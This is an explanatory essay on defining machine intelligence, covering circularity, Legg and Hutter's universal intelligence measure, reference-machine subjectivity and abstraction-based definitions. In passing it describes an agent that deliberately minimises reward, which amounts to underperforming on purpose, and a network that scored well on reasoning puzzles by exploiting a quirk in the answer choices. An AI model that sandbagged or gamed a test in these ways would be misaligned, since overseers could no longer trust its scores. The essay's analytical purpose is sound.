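# Defining machine intelligence by the capacity for abstraction: circularity, goals and the "I know it when I see it" objection

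## What makes a definition of intelligence circular?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with broad intelligence that isn't limited to particular tasks. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. One old answer is that intelligence is the capacity for abstraction, which means forming and using representations that keep some features of a thing or situation and drop others, so that they apply to many cases. A physicist abstracts when she treats a planet as a point with a mass, and a child does so in a small way when he recognises an oddly shaped chair as a chair. Critics of abstraction-based definitions complain that they are circular, or that they leave each observer to decide what counts as intelligent. A definition can have one of these problems without the other, though people often conflate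 them.

In a typical exchange, an engineer proposes that a machine is intelligent if it can abstract. A colleague brings up the bank's coin-sorting machine, which responds to a coin's diameter and ignores its date and portrait, so it can sort any number of coins it hasn't handled before. The engineer says that surely isn't abstracting and, when asked what is, answers that abstracting is what intelligent beings do when they pick out the features that matter. This may well be true, but it doesn't help the colleague judge an unfamiliar machine, because deciding whether the machine abstracts now requires knowing whether it is intelligent.

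The link between machine intelligence and abstraction is as old as the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for ten people to spend two months studying, among other things, how to make machines "form abstractions and concepts". They worked from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wrote that some types of abstraction could be "distinctly defined" and others less distinctly, and that somebody should try to classify them. In a statement attached to the typescript, Minsky said he thought a trial-and-error machine with no way of abstracting from what it senses would get through a complicated environment "only through painfully slow steps".

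Abstraction was one item on a list that also included language and self-improvement, not a definition of intelligence. The typescript of McCarthy and colleagues comes closest to a definition in a mailing list from after the summer project, which describes the problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". That wording leaves the decision to whoever applies the word "intelligent". Half a century later, McCarthy (2007) asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on relating it to human intelligence, and answered "Not yet". He explained that researchers could not yet say in general which kinds of computational procedure they wanted to call intelligent.

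Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some seventy definitions, of which eighteen come from dictionaries and other collective sources, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Eight of the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists mention abstraction or abstract thinking. None of the AI researchers' definitions do, but half of them use the word "goal". Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, amounted to the same thing. They summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they had already turned into a mathematical measure called universal intelligence.

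### What a definition can be for

Whether a circular definition is harmful depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several purposes, four of which matter here.

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. It is wrong if people use the word differently, but some circularity does little harm because the reader already speaks the language. Legg and Hutter quote the Longman dictionary's definition of intelligence as "the ability to learn, understand, and think about things", which is adequate for someone who has just met the word "intelligence" and knows the other words.

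A stipulative definition, by contrast, assigns a meaning that need not match earlier use. The encyclopedia's example defines "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and nobody can object that real raimexes are different.

What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication lies between these. To explicate a rough concept is to sharpen it, keeping its central uses and stipulating the rest. Mathematicians did this to the ordered pair when they defined ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The definition makes x a member of a member of the pair, an idea nobody would have had about ordered pairs before. Mathematicians tolerate this oddity because the definition preserves the one property they need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match.

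Finally, a definition can fix a measurement, as in "let one foot be the present length of that rod". Scientists call a definition operational when it consists of a procedure for measuring or testing.

Most people who propose a definition of machine intelligence are after an explication, or an operational definition, or the two together. They want to take a word that works tolerably well for people and make it usable on things that are not people. For that purpose the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supplies the relevant demand, which it states for stipulated terms and partly extends to explications: the definition has to fix how to use the term, since the user has nothing else to go on. A circular definition is one that a person can understand or apply only if that person already has the concept, and so it lets down exactly the user it was for. It need not be false. (Some circles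 are harmless, as when mathematicians define each power of a number by means of the power before it.)

### Four ways of going round

A definition is most plainly circular when it contains the word it defines, as in the opening exchange. This happens in print too. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, consider what may be the most common definition of artificial intelligence, the ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence. They call it circular because it leaves human intelligence undefined. Strictly, it is more incomplete than circular, because an independent account of human intelligence from psychologists would fill the gap. But people usually offer the definition as if that account had already been given.

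More often, a definition is circular because it relies on a near-synonym of "intelligence". Many entries in the collection use "understand" or "comprehend", and the entry from Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve*, is just "cognitive ability". The educational writer Stephen Downes, in his blog essay *On Intelligence*, traces "intelligence" to the Latin *intellegere*, to perceive or understand, so defining it as the capacity to understand comes close to translating it. One way to tell a near-synonym from a real analysis is to see whether it changes disagreements. Suppose two people disagree about whether a chess program is intelligent. If they disagree in the same way, and for the same reasons, about whether it understands chess, the new word has not clarified their dispute. "Abstraction" is open to the same suspicion. If the engineer's only ground for denying that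 the coin sorter abstracts is that coin sorters are obviously not intelligent, then "abstracts", though it sounds technical, has also become a near-synonym of "is intelligent".

A different fault is to name an effect as its own cause, and Molière supplied the classic example. In his comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a panel of doctors asks a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. He replies in mock Latin that it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they admit him to the profession. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* describes two unattractive ways to read this answer. If the dormitive virtue is only the fact that opium regularly makes people sleep, the candidate has repeated the question. If it is some further thing inside the opium, the answer isn't circular, but nobody has any idea what the thing is. John Locke made the same complaint about mental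 faculties in 1689, arguing that to appeal to them is in effect to say that understanding is the work of "something able to understand".

*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) describes this circularity in the case of intelligence. An observer sees clever behaviour, infers an inner capacity from it, and then credits that capacity with producing the behaviour. Replacing "intelligence" with "the power of abstraction" does not help if the behaviour is still the only evidence for the power. Downes gives the example of a car, which can travel a certain distance without stopping because it has an engine that anyone can inspect. He wants a similar mechanism for intelligence, and objects that explanations by will, agency, memory or identity merely postulate a thing that embodies the capacity in question.

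Still, the candidate's answer may not be completely empty. Taylor notes that it at least directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. Taylor also notes that comparisons are better than the bare claim, as in saying that Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because only Laura had taken something with a dormitive virtue. Similarly, it is informative to say that one program solved a puzzle by abstracting while another had memorised the answer, because someone can change the puzzle's surface details and see which program still solves it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), described the candidate's trick as itself an abstraction, because it replaces a concrete predicate with an abstract noun. He wrote that everyone is supposed to know that this changes the language but not the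 thought, and that he had known it too, up to a certain point in his own work.

The remaining kind of circularity involves measurement. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow, offered it as a starting point until observation allowed something broader, and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word. Later writers quote it as a blunder, and Downes calls a version of it obviously circular. But as a way of fixing a measurement it isn't circular, because a researcher can name the tests, give them to people, and call the result anything. Boring could then report real findings, such as that children tend to keep about the same rank in their group as they grow, and that scores on different tests share a common factor.

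Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test becomes circular when someone asks what makes a test an *intelligence* test. He would count a new test, such as a maze for rats, only if it correlated with intelligence as he had defined it, which meant with the tests psychologists already had. Each new test is therefore validated by older ones, and Boring did not go into how the oldest were validated. If their designers had simply kept the items on which people they already thought bright did well, the whole series would rest on those first impressions, and no score could correct them. The definition also rules out counterexamples. When the army found competent surgeons who scored low, Boring did not take this as evidence against the tests. He held that the surgeons had knowledge and skill, which are different from intelligence, and had presumably acquired them late.

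In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned readers not to think of an intelligence test as something like a foot rule. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length, whether in a heap of bricks or a collection of chlorine molecules. Choosing a particular rod to define the foot therefore does no harm, because anyone who distrusts the rod can check lengths in other ways. There is no such independent check on an intelligence test whose only support is that it agrees with earlier opinions about who is intelligent.

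### "I know it when I see it"

The phrase "I know it when I see it" comes from the United States Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis, who managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film, Louis Malle's *The Lovers*, and had fined him a total of $2,500. The Court reversed the conviction in June 1964. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result in a short separate opinion, which UMKC School of Law's *Regulation of Obscenity* reprints. He concluded that the Constitution allows criminal punishment only for "hard-core pornography". He declined to define that term and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he said that this film was not hard-core pornography.

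Stewart's "I know it when I see it" has a different flaw from circularity. A circular definition at least offers a rule, though a newcomer will have trouble following it. Stewart gave only a verdict on one film and an assurance that he could judge others, so a cinema manager couldn't learn from his sentence which films to show. He didn't claim to be offering a criterion, so a critic who accused him of arguing in a circle would be missing the point.

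Other opinions in the same case, which FindLaw reproduces, come close to some of the faults above. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, asked who could define "hard core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity", which is the complaint about near-synonyms. Justice John Marshall Harlan, also dissenting, conceded that the matter ultimately depends on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges". Someone who says we will recognise AGI when it arrives is in Stewart's position, and possibly in Harlan's.

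### A definition with no judge in it

Kolmogorov complexity is a related concept whose definition mentions no mind, purpose or observer. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a thousand binary digits that repeats "01" five hundred times has a small K, because a very short program prints it. If the digits come from a thousand tosses of a fair coin instead, almost certainly no program will do much better than one that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it. There are 2^1000 strings of a thousand digits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short. (The choice of programming language changes K, but only by an amount that has a fixed limit whatever the string.) Someone with no opinion about which systems are intelligent can follow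 every step of this. The definition is harder to apply because, as McCarthy observed, proving that a given program is the shortest is an unsolvable problem. Whether finding a short program for something amounts to abstracting from it is a further question.

### Three questions for any proposal

A definition of intelligence can fail in ways that have little to do with one another, so it helps to put the same questions to each one:

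1. Can someone apply it without already knowing which systems are intelligent?
2. Would two strangers who applied it separately agree?
3. Does it classify clear cases correctly?

A definition of intelligence can easily avoid circularity and still be wrong. If an intelligent thing were defined as anything that weighs more than a kilogram, two strangers with a pair of scales would always agree on what qualifies, but paving stones would count as intelligent. A fixed battery of human tests also produces good agreement. Gignac and Szodorai build this into their operational definition by requiring "veridical scoring", which means marking against objective criteria that people widely accept. But such a battery can give badly wrong results for machines. McCarthy's example is digit span, the length of the sequence of digits that a child can repeat back. It correlates well with a child's other intellectual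 abilities, but it is trivial for even an extremely limited computer.

Checking a definition against clear cases, systems that we already call intelligent or unintelligent, is not circular if we can then apply the definition without relying on those earlier judgements. People could recognise plenty of gold before chemists found out what gold is, and they would have rejected any account that excluded all of it. But once chemists had the atomic number, they could test a doubtful nugget without asking a jeweller, and they could tell the jeweller that some of the stock was fake. The imagined test designers' procedure, by contrast, is viciously circular because the test's only support is its agreement with earlier opinion.

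So the list of clear cases should be short and its examples dull, because people are likely to change their minds about more exciting ones. The clear cases of intelligence should include an adult who learns an unfamiliar card game from its rules. The list should also include things that clearly lack intelligence, such as a paving stone and, I think most people would agree, a coin sorter. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. By 2013, machines had been beating the best human players for about fifteen years, and hardly anyone thought those machines had general intelligence.

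## How do Legg and Hutter define machine intelligence?

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a measure called universal intelligence. It gives a low score to a chess computer that beats every human player but can do nothing else, as any sensible measure of general intelligence should, and nobody has to recognise intelligence to apply it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts the verbal version among the closest things researchers have to a consensus. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a team that included Legg and Hutter, used the measure to describe a scale from human-level machines to a theoretical maximum.

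### From psychologists' definitions to an equation

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. The definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, such as an environment or a problem. They refer to success, adjustment or "profit", which makes sense only if the individual has an objective. They also stress learning and new situations, so the individual can't have known everything about its surroundings beforehand. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as the ability of an agent to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

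Legg and Hutter deliberately left abstraction out of their definition. The psychologist Lewis Terman had defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and they objected that this merely replaced the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking. They viewed more favorably a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists abstract thinking alongside reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They considered intelligence to be the effect of such capacities, and thought that quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. An agent may well need abstraction to do well in many environments, but under their definition its intelligence depends only on how well it does.

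Legg and Hutter turned the phrase into mathematics using a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads and keeps both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an agent that notices can do better by changing its guess.

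The full definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is just a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It includes games of chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the toss.
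- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Calculating V requires a decision about how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it is behind. Researchers usually discount later rewards at some fixed rate. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on a rate that somebody had to pick, so they admitted only environments in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then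 part of each environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of an environment, and every extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights have to be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent in an unknown environment is in the same position as the person taking the test, so the measure should favour agents that prefer simple explanations, at least on average.

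Success has to be measured on average because a good bet can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, so a player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive.

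*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the definition as a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind its weights. Legg and Hutter's argument does seem to have a gap here, because Occam's razor is advice to an agent about what to believe, and it takes a further step to conclude that a test of intelligence should give most of its weight to the simplest problems.

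Legg and Hutter used their formula to rank some agents by argument, without computing scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learning program ranks higher. It keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, and one time in ten it tries a random action. It can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue misses even trivial ones.

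AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described several years earlier, is at the top of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and at first gives each one the weight 2^(−K). It revises these weights as observations come in and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can have a higher universal intelligence, because AIXI is defined to maximise the quantity that the formula adds up. However, no computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the finished model.

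### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A performs perfectly in the simplest one and poorly in the others, while Agent B performs moderately well in the simplest one and well in the others.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
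| Second | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A's universal intelligence is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575. B's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.55. A therefore counts as slightly more intelligent, although B does much better in two of the three environments.

If the complexities are reversed, so that the first environment takes 3 bits to specify and the third takes 1, A's score falls to 0.125 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.275, and B's rises to 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6625. B now has more than twice A's score, although neither agent has changed.

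In the full measure, as in the example, the score depends heavily on the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the same objection with a cut-off of 100 bits. Almost all environments are more complex than that, but performance in the others almost completely determines the score, so a genius who is careless with easy problems would do badly.

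### The reference machine

The complexities can also be reversed outside the toy example, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it, and the formula doesn't specify which language to use. A language designer could provide a single short command for the third environment and leave programmers to spell out the first one step by step.

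This hardly matters for long strings, because K can change only by a limited, fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent in the formula, so adding a fixed number of bits to it multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. A shift of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A shift of a hundred bits would change it by a factor of 2^100.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents was more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, provided that people used simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how severe the effect could be by constructing a "dogmatic prior", where "prior" means the initial weights on environments. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they describe an environment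 that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. An AIXI that uses these weights will stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. It never finds out that it isn't in this environment, because everything it sees while following the policy is consistent with being there. If it plans more than one step ahead, such an AIXI can end up predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

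Even AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a given Legg-Hutter measure if its prior is bad enough. If AIXI's prior is held constant instead, the measure's reference machine can be chosen so that AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy very nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

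The natural reply is that nobody would choose such perverse machines. Legg and Joel Veness tested this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by drawing random environment programs from a simple machine based on a minimal programming language called BF. They reported that the test behaved as they expected from the theory, and that small modifications to the machine made no qualitative difference. Because this was the first and only machine they had tried, they took the result as a hopeful sign that the machine wasn't special. I think that is fair, but one machine and its slight variants are a small sample.

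A more principled reply would say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred weighting of machines from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but no such weighting exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short translation program. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice back to the standard machine. Judging by their figures, it might not even exclude the dogmatic machines. If the agent is to follow the favoured policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translation in the other direction has to include the favoured policy, but that can also be short if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing".

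Other researchers have tried to fix the AIXI agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration method can reduce the damage from a bad prior, because an agent that sometimes breaks the rules will discover that nothing terrible happens. This helps AIXI learn, but it doesn't change Legg and Hutter's measure, which is a weighted sum and still needs a choice of weights.

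Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may be a problem in practice as well as in theory. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. This would make the score more relevant to people, but somebody would have to decide which tasks are of human interest, and the formula was meant to make that sort of judgement unnecessary.

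### Where the goal sits

π is only a rule for choosing actions, and nothing in it has to represent a goal. The environment determines what counts as success, because the environment generates the rewards. If the coin-tossing game paid out for wrong guesses, it would be a different environment, but the agent facing it could be the same.

Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because a tester has to convey the goal to the agent and can't assume that it understands language. Animal trainers solve the same problem with treats. In a narrow sense, a dog's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broader sense it is to do whatever trick the trainer has in mind. Legg and Hutter admitted that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, since the universe does not provide rewards. But they did not want the agent to control its own rewards, because a perfect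 agent would then give itself the maximum, rather like a person taking drugs.

This has an odd result for systems with no reward to pursue. A route-planning program, for example, might answer any question about the shortest way between two towns without trying to obtain anything. The formula still gives it a score, because any rule that produces outputs can stand in for π, but that score depends on the rewards its outputs happen to earn. The program does well in an environment that displays maps and rewards short routes, but badly in one that rewards long routes, where it never improves because it doesn't use the reward signal. A much more capable question-answering system would have the same handicap if it ignored rewards.

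An agent can also score low deliberately. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises reward and gets the lowest possible score. This is as hard as getting the highest score, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other. Because the formula measures ability and motivation together, a low score can mean that a system is incapable, indifferent to the reward, or skilfully working against it.

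Legg and Hutter anticipated part of this. They granted that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but said that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The route planner is a counterexample to that answer, because drivers can observe its ability and make use of it. The drivers have the goal and the program has the ability. (Whether a definition of intelligence should mention goals at all is a separate dispute, which has its own section below.)

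The mathematics can work without rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI so that environments produce only observations and the agent maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible history. This moves the goal from the environment into the agent, but it doesn't help much with the route planner, because somebody would still have to decide which utility function to attribute to it.

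### Objections about computing, cost and method

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter answered that they were offering a definition, which needn't be a practical test, and they drew a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a large number of statistical tests. But if someone defined randomness as passing those particular tests, a clever programmer could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argued that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and keep improving the tests. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint about computability, but it helps less with the choice of reference machine,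 because there are many ideals and no agreed way of choosing one.

A second complaint is that the formula has no term for the computing resources an agent uses. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, including those of Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, do mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter considered this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent faces them anyway. If they aren't, it would be strange to deny that a vastly powerful new computer was intelligent just because it used a lot of resources. Nor would anyone call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

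The rat example shows that intelligence isn't ability divided by brain size, but time could still matter. The formula counts turns, so an agent that thinks for a thousand years before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found this hard to accept, and added that if the amount of computation doesn't matter, exhaustive search becomes a respectable way to build an intelligent machine. The measure does account for how quickly an agent learns from its observations, which is one kind of efficiency.

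The third objection is that the formula scores only an agent's behaviour, not how the agent produces it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Both concluded that a system could behave intelligently without real intelligence or understanding. Legg and Hutter called their approach "unabashedly functional". If a gigantic table succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would have the powerful machine they wanted and wouldn't mind how it worked. They replied that the formula already includes any environment where understanding makes a measurable difference to performance, and that they weren't sure what "understanding" meant if it made no such difference.

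Block's table has an exact counterpart in the theory. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's first moves in a table and then repeating an arbitrary action, because later rewards count for very little. Such an agent has almost the highest possible universal intelligence but abstracts nothing, although whoever compiled the table would have needed a great deal of ability. Legg and Hutter would be happy to use the agent, but someone who thinks that intelligence *is* abstraction will take it as a refutation of their formula.

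### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn the definition into a test for a person, an ape or a program, whatever its speed. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which gets better the longer the test runs.

Sampling environments at random and stopping after a fixed number of turns would not have been enough, so they replaced K with a computable quantity, the length of the program that generates an environment plus the logarithm of its longest response time. A short program therefore counts as more complex if it can take a long time to respond. They excluded environments in which the examinee's actions can permanently stop affecting its rewards, since those can't be used to distinguish agents. They also let rewards run from −1 to 1 and required each environment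 to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average. In a simple balanced game, the examinee might see a white ball in one of three cells and a black ball in another, and gain a point for pressing the button under the white ball or lose one for pressing the button under the black ball.

The test resembles a series of video games that get harder when the player does well. It begins with the simplest environments and a time slot of one microsecond, and each later slot is 50% longer than the one before. The level of complexity changes in proportion to the average reward, so an examinee at level 4 who averages 0.5 moves up to level 5, and one who averages −0.5 drops to level 3. No environment is repeated, so the examinee can't memorise answers. An examinee also can't benefit from failing on purpose to return to easier environments, because dropping a level requires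 bad scores. The final result is the average reward over all the environments used.

These details can greatly affect the result. A person who needs about a second for each action would score zero in each of the first thirty-five slots, because they are all too short for her to do anything. Together they last less than three seconds, but each counts as much in the average as a later slot that lasts a minute or more. After six minutes she will have completed about forty-six environments, so even if she plays perfectly in the last eleven, her score can't be higher than about 0.24. A fast program could get close to 1 in the same time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe knew that speed matters a lot in a short test. They say that a tester who knows something about the examinee can change the starting values, and they also provide a version that ignores time. When they published the design, testing it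 on real subjects was still first on their list of future work.

The anytime test removes the infinite sums and the uncomputable K. It also relies less on the simplest environments, because it moves on to harder ones. But the tester still has to supply a reference machine or choose a class of environments directly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also note that much of the complexity of human surroundings comes from other people, whereas a randomly generated environment almost certainly contains no other intelligent agents. They suggest adding such agents by hand.

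### Putting the three questions to the formula

In principle, someone can apply universal intelligence without already knowing which systems are intelligent. Every symbol in the formula refers to programs, their lengths, probabilities or rewards, so a person with no opinion about coin sorters could still use the definition to derive a score for one. The formula contains no near-synonym of "intelligent" and does not appeal to a hidden power to explain clever behaviour. It therefore avoids the verbal circularity that Legg and Hutter complained of in Terman.

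Two people who applied Legg and Hutter's formula separately would agree if they had first chosen the same reference machine. Otherwise, they might rank two agents in opposite orders without either having made a mistake. This disagreement is better than one over "I know it when I see it", because each person can write down the machine they used and the other can check the calculation. But the formula gives them no way to settle which machine is right.

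Legg and Hutter's measure gives scores but sets no threshold for intelligence, so it can only be checked on whether it ranks clear cases in the right order. It probably does if the reference machine is an ordinary one. A paving stone, treated as an agent that always does nothing, scores slightly above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. A coin sorter's fixed rule is useful in very few environments. An adult who can learn an unfamiliar card game should score far higher than either. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do in general, because they thought human brains might be so specialised for processing human senses that some learning algorithms would outscore them.

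On a dogmatic machine, by contrast, the paving stone could rank near the top. A tester who rejects that machine for this reason relies on an earlier judgement about paving stones, which is no more viciously circular than it was in the case of gold. But obvious cases like this rule out only the most extreme machines. Many reasonable ones would remain, and although all of them would rank the card player above the stone, they could still rank A and B differently.

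## Who defines intelligence by abstraction, and why?

If intelligence is measured only by how much reward a system collects, a look-up table can score almost as high as AIXI. People who find this unacceptable want a definition that also covers what happens inside the system, and abstraction is one of the first candidates they consider.

Many researchers regard abstraction as a necessary ingredient of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, calls conceptual abstraction and analogy-making "key abilities" behind people's capacity to learn, reason and adapt. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes abstraction as perhaps the most basic operation behind general intelligence, but lists analogy and composition alongside it. Claims like these can be true without defining intelligence, because a system could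 have a necessary ingredient and still not be intelligent.

Others treat abstraction, or something close to it, as the essence of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's collaborator, titled a 2001 essay "Analogy as the core of cognition". In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about the dangers of AGI, Thane Ruthenis (2023) equates general intelligence with the ability to build and use new abstract objects of any kind. Ruthenis holds that a system either has this ability or lacks it. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) starts from analogy and arrives at a formula.

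### Why a score might not be enough

The AI researcher Richard Ngo paraphrased Legg and Hutter's definition in his essay series *AGI safety from first principles*. A reader commented that the definition makes intelligence beneficial by definition. If being intelligent just means doing well across environments, nobody can ask whether more intelligence generally helps. The reader imagined an agent that others trust because it can prove that it isn't very clever. This agent might do better than a cleverer one, and it would then count as the more intelligent of the two, which seems odd.

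Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be an improvement. He still thought that behavioural wording had been a good start, when people were more reluctant to talk about AGI. He also said that a process definition would be much more valuable even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as the behavioural one. He wanted it to give insight into why the agents ended up in that order. He had not yet written such a definition.

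Mitchell's survey gives an example of how a program can score well on a reasoning test without doing the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Raven's Progressive Matrices are puzzles in which shapes change along the rows and columns of a grid, and the solver picks the figure that belongs in the blank square. To train neural networks on such puzzles, researchers generated 70,000 of them by computer. They made each puzzle's seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer, so a solver could find the right answer by picking the most common shape, shading and size among the choices. Another team then trained a network on the answer choices alone. Mitchell reports that it scored about 90%, while college students who saw the whole puzzle scored about 84%.

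The network scored higher than the students, so by that measure it was better at abstract reasoning. An account of how each found the answers would explain why the network's success depended on a quirk in the answer choices and predict that it would fail on puzzles without the quirk. A process definition should make such explanations and predictions possible for systems in general. It should specify what a system carries over from problems it has solved to new ones, and what someone would have to change to make it more intelligent.

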